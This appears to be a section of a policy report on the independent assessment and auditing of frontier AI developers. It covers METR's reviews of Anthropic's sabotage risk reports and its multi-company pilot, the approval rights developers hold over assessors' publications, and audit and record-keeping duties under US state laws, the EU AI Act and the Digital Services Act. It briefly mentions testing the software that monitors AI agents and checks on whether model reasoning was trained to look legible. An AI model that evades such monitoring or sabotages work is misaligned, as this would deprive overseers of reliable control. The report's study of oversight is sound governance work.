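METR reviewed further reports by Anthropic in 2026 and stated which text it had read. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted text and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In a second project, METR reviewed only the section on models automating research and development in Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) promised a further review of that section if the public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could publish a weaker text alongside a favourable review of a stronger one.

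### Questionnaires for whole companies

In early 2026, METR moved from reviewing single models to assessing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covered the risks from AI agents that the developers used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

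METR gathered part of this information with a questionnaire. Some of the answers were companies' statements about their own conduct. For example, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) mentions companies stating that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR considered these statements together with its own experiments, public documents and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It could test the models itself, but it depended on what the companies chose to tell it for much of what happened inside them.

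The pilot was most useful for governance because METR did not tie it to a product launch. A review that begins just before a release can miss a model that only the company's own engineers use, like the coding model in the worked case. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, when it could also ask who approves internal use and request the approvals.

A few months later, for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the key claims in the pilot questionnaire. It also provided a technical guide, information about some internal incidents, other test scores, and access to the model and its reasoning. Updating an old questionnaire saves time, and an assessor can compare the two sets of answers and ask about whatever has changed. Unchanged answers may have been carried over without being rechecked, so an assessor could also ask who rechecked each answer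 and when.

Like METR, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sends developers questions. It asked companies 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, for the independent experts who grade the companies in its AI Safety Index. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) included questions about the terms on which developers worked with outside evaluators, such as the longest period of continuous access before a release and whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval. Answers to the access question included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks".

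Anyone can read these answers, including employees and evaluators who know whether they are true. METR asked more probing questions and could follow up, but the public can't see most of what the companies told it. A developer could combine the two methods by publishing its answers to the harmless questions, such as how long it gave outside testers, and sharing the sensitive answers only with an assessor.

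### Who can change or stop a report

METR has been unusually open about the power that developers had over its publications.

| Assessment | What the developers could do | What METR wrote about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication | The redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's pilot report (October 2025) | Anthropic reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic made no modifications |
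| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | The companies could redact or anonymise their own information and leave the pilot silently, but had no right to approve the report | METR removed some interesting supporting details and avoided some unflattering claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | METR made no changes it considered problematic, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight |

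METR disclosed at the time that OpenAI had set the same condition for a 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR described the absence of an approval right in the Frontier Risk Report as a meaningful improvement. The improvement lasted about five weeks, until the next evaluation of an OpenAI model. Developers evidently negotiate these terms for each project, so readers can't infer much from good terms in one report about the terms of the next.

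METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information and would not interfere with conclusions about risk. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The good record so far is only mildly reassuring, because METR's conclusions about Anthropic's pilot report, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were broadly favourable on the risks that mattered most, so neither company had much reason to interfere. An approval right becomes important when an assessor wants to publish something that could delay a launch.

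Because companies could leave the pilot silently, readers know that four completed it but not whether any others started and withdrew. Each company could see METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay. METR offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers, and it admitted that the same concern had influenced smaller decisions, such as when to object to a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. Leaving out claims that can't be defended is ordinary good practice, but relevance is easier to dispute, particularly when an assessor needs the company's future cooperation.

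Money is less of a concern with METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments. However, developers have given it access to models and free use of them. A developer can withdraw that access, which may be worth more to a small research organisation than a fee.

Better contracts could solve some of these problems. They could list the kinds of information a developer may remove, such as trade secrets and details that would help someone build a weapon, and give the developer a fixed number of days to object. They could also let the assessor state publicly that the developer had blocked a passage or left the project. Common standards would help, because a single assessor who insists on such terms may lose the work to another. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has published its first standard. According to Brundage and colleagues,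 it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the result and lets evaluators choose their methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued an initial statement of best practices.

### Working inside a developer

An assessor who works inside the company doesn't have to rely entirely on documents the company has selected. In a project that contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration, which began separately from the wider assessment.

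The task was technical, and METR doesn't mention approvals, minutes or other governance records in its account. But the same arrangement could be very useful to an assessor looking for such records. An embedded assessor could open the release tickets directly, sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether to launch a model, and hear from staff in casual conversation about a tool that isn't on any list. If the safety officer approved a report two days late, the assessor might notice that week, before anyone had prepared an explanation.

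Working in the company's office doesn't guarantee any of this. Company systems show each user only what their permissions allow, so an embedded assessor might see every message about a monitoring tool but none of the papers that went to the board. People also tend to become less critical of colleagues they like. Before starting, the assessor should therefore agree in writing with the company which records they can see, which meetings they can attend and what they can tell the public afterwards. They should also keep a dated list of every request the company refuses, with the reason it gives, and have the right to publish at least the number of refusals.

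## What do laws and standards require developers to record and auditors to examine?

Developers can refuse METR's requests for documents because METR's assessments are voluntary. New laws remove some of this freedom, but their requirements differ. A law can require a developer to publish a document, to keep one in case a regulator asks for it, or to let an independent auditor examine its records. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a developer could publish an excellent description of its release procedure but keep no tickets, or store all its tickets for ten years without any outsider reading them.

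| Law | Start | Main governance record | Who can see it | Outside audit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework that describes internal governance | The public | Not required | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Safety framework and yearly audit report | The public, with redactions | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
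| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Enforcement from August 2026 | Records of key decisions about systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2023 for the first very large platforms | Yearly audit report | The Commission, and the public with redactions | Every year | 6% of worldwide turnover |

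The Digital Services Act is the nearest legal precedent for a compulsory audit of an AI developer, although it covers online platforms and search engines, not AI developers as such.

The three state laws are aimed at the same few companies. In Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also points out that a developer without an office in any of the three states is still covered if people there can use its models.

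### Duties to publish

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company responds to serious incidents, how it manages risks from using a model internally, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry all this out (DLA Piper, 2025).

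A sentence such as "our safety committee reviews each release" might satisfy the clause on internal governance, which doesn't require the developer to publish an organisation chart, committee minutes or any completed approvals. But the developer must also comply with its framework, so the state can enforce a specific commitment made there. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "senior leaders consider safety where appropriate" to "the head of safety approves every release".

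Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define the term. A company might replace its head of safety's veto with a vote by a committee of product managers and call the change administrative. An auditor should therefore compare the versions rather than rely on the company's list of material changes.

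New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

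The main difference that could matter for governance records is that New York gives broad powers to make and enforce rules to its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the department will administer the law, and developers will report safety incidents to the department. Officials who are used to asking banks for board papers may well want similar records from AI developers, though they haven't yet had the chance to show how far they will use these powers.

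### Duties to keep

The EU AI Act relies more on records that a regulator can demand. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and adds duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation up to date, including a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation would help an auditor learn what the company knew about a model, but would be less helpful for learning who approved its release.

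The Code of Practice deals more directly with governance. Signatories agree to allocate responsibilities under Commitment 8, and also to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions involved in assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Those decisions would presumably include releasing a model that had crossed a threshold. Signatories keep their documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market.

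Developers don't have to store all these records in one place, and can compile them when the AI Office asks. This spares staff from copying every ticket into a second archive, but officials should request the original records along with any summary the company compiles later.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover an organisation chart or the minutes of a release decision, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. Article 92 also lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

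A provider that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to answers to the Commission, so it wouldn't directly protect a private auditor who received a false representation letter. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a yearly outside audit of the provider's governance, so the records may go without independent review unless the Commission asks for them.

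### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally tracking the California and New York regimes but adding an independent audit requirement. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

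Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its framework, so reading the framework and the procedures behind it is only part of the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from making companies document how they manage AI risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended.

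The audit report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the audit method, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing them. An organisation chart could show that these people were designated, but evidence that they were empowered would have to come from events, such as the safety officer delaying the launch in the worked case.

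#### What the auditor can see

Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the Act. The Act doesn't list minutes, tickets or representation letters. An auditor can reasonably argue that board minutes are necessary to judge how much power the head of safety has, and a developer can reply that a summary is enough. The Act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. It also doesn't mention interviews, which the word "materials" doesn't easily cover.

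A developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials. A ban on note-taking would harm the audit more than the other restrictions.

The Act requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, and to keep any information they redact from published documents for five years. But it imposes no general duty to keep the tickets, messages and minutes that the auditor needs, so the auditor's contract still has to prohibit the developer from routinely deleting them.

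#### The worked case under Illinois law

The developer in the worked case failed to get approval in time for three of its 14 deployments. Illinois law would treat the three differently, because it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

The internal coding model had 600 users, all inside the company, so it wasn't deployed in this sense. It could still fall within the audit, because a framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". The Act doesn't set the number of employees at which use becomes extensive. The preview model went to three customers, which counts as deployment unless the main purpose was to research, develop or evaluate the model. A developer could easily call a preview an evaluation. The public model of 14 November is the only one that was clearly deployed.

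Even that release would break the law only if the company's framework required the safety officer's approval. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but leaves most of the content to the developer. A company that promised little could therefore get a better audit report than one that promised a lot and broke its promises three times. The Facebook assessments had the same weakness, although under the Act the state can punish a developer that breaks its promises.

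An auditor who found 11 of 14 approvals in order might conclude that the developer had "substantially complied" and list the other three as deviations. Readers who looked only at the overall conclusion would miss the most important finding. The Act also requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying limited or reasonable assurance, so readers will have to check the report's description of its method to see how much work the auditor did.

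#### Who reads the report, and what directors receive

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought that officials might have them. The state would find it hard to judge whether a redaction was justified if it could see only the redacted report and the company's explanation.

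Whistleblower rules also create records that auditors can use. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously, and must send monthly updates to those who do. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. An auditor could compare the reporting system with each quarter's board papers. If staff made five reports and the directors received three, the auditor should find out who removed the other two. These rules are outside the section that the audit must test, but the comparison would be good evidence about internal controls.

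#### False statements and penalties

A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it arguably covers a representation letter to an auditor. This would give the letter some of the legal force that a letter in a voluntary audit may lack.

The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who signed a letter without asking anyone whether it was true might have acted in good faith, but would find it hard to show that doing so was reasonable. The exemption therefore encourages executives to check before they sign, which makes their signatures better evidence. However, the penalty falls on the company rather than the person who signed.

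The Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to qualify, and the fine for each later violation at $3 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. The publicity would discourage this, and the higher fines for later violations would make it expensive to repeat. Only the Attorney General, not private citizens, can sue under the Act.

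### Who can be an auditor

There may not be enough people who can do these audits. Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, was comfortable with the requirement because small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work, as quoted in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers nevertheless postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Specialist firms may understand the models better, while accounting firms have more practice in testing approvals and reading minutes, so joint teams seem the obvious solution. The Act allows this, since an auditor can contract with technical experts without employing them.

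Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the audit's result. It doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, or stop a developer's employee from joining the audit firm and auditing her old team.

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct such audits. They can't evaluate controls they designed, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer within 12 months after the audit. The enacted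 version only forbids them to seek or accept one while they are taking part in the audit. This is a weaker protection, because an auditor may hope for a job with the developer and wait until the audit is over to ask for it.

The most useful part of AB 1405 for governance evidence concerns the report. The auditor has to state whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards, and describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". An auditor who asked for board minutes and received only extracts would have to disclose this if the gap was material. (Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following their own professional standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects.)

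Registered auditors must also keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. This could conflict with the restrictions that Illinois allows, because an auditor might have little to keep if a developer in San Francisco let it take no notes or copies. An audit of only Illinois duties may not count as a covered audit in California. But the same controls would usually also serve SB 53, so a careful auditor would probably plan to meet both sets of rules.

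SB 813 concerns a smaller group of auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them for reasons such as misrepresentations in audit reports or inadequate documentation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

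Developers may still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed the recognised standards will be relevant but not conclusive. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The final version is better for the quality of evidence because a court can give more weight to an auditor who searched the deployment logs than to one who read a chart and a policy.

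### The audits of large online platforms

Cooley compares the Illinois audit with audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports came out in late 2024, so this system is several years ahead of the Illinois one.

Auditors get broader access than in Illinois. Platforms must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral or written questions. If the auditor couldn't examine something or reach a conclusion about it, the report must explain why. The Commission's detailed rules also require reasonable assurance, while Illinois doesn't specify a level of assurance.

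Each audit partly covers governance. Under Article 41, a large platform needs a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the management body. The head of compliance reports directly to that body and can't be removed without its approval. An auditor could check the reporting line on an organisation chart, the budget in the accounts, and the meetings with directors in the minutes. AI laws could use almost the same wording to require a head of safety.

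Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. Illinois requires recommendations where applicable, but doesn't require the developer to respond to them in this way. A "positive with comments" opinion has the same drawback as a financial audit opinion that uses the phrase "subject to".

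Platforms in the EU choose and pay their own auditors, as AI developers will in Illinois. The EU limits the resulting conflicts of interest by barring auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit, and by capping an auditor's service at ten consecutive years.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

A developer may answer questions about its governance by pointing to existing certificates. Two especially relevant ones involve some of the records discussed here.

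ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's AI work. To certify a company, an auditor checks that top management has assigned responsibilities and authority, that the company carries out internal audits, and that top management reviews the whole management system at planned intervals. The company must keep evidence of the results of these reviews, so the auditor will normally see something like minutes. However, the standard only requires top management to carry out the review, and a review by executives isn't the same as oversight by a board.

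A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion is that the board is independent of management and oversees internal control. Another is that management, with the board's oversight, sets up reporting lines and appropriate authorities. Auditors typically test these by examining organisation charts and board or committee minutes. They also obtain a representation letter from management. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

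A good SOC 2 Type 2 report is evidence that a company can follow its own procedures, but it usually covers information security, sometimes with availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. The auditor might confirm that directors discussed security every quarter without asking whether they ever saw the results of tests of a model's ability to help build biological weapons. An ISO certificate has a similar limit, because the company defines the scope of the management system and sets many of its objectives. The certificate could cover a customer-service product and leave out the team that trains the company's frontier models.

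For the same reason, neither document would show that the safety officer approved the November model two days late, unless her approval was one of the controls in scope. A developer could include it by asking its SOC 2 auditors to test every release approval against its safety framework, since they can report on additional criteria alongside the usual ones. When a developer presents a certificate, an outside reader should therefore first check which teams, models and commitments it covers.

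### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

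These are sensible requests, and a board committee with proper minutes would give auditors much more evidence than they have had so far. But the accord isn't legally enforceable. A company that appointed an auditor and then refused to show the committee's minutes would face public criticism at most, unless a separate law applied.

The accord can't replace the Illinois audit either. Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The accord's voluntary promise to hire an auditor doesn't meet that condition, so signatories that qualify as large frontier developers in Illinois will still need an audit there from 2028.
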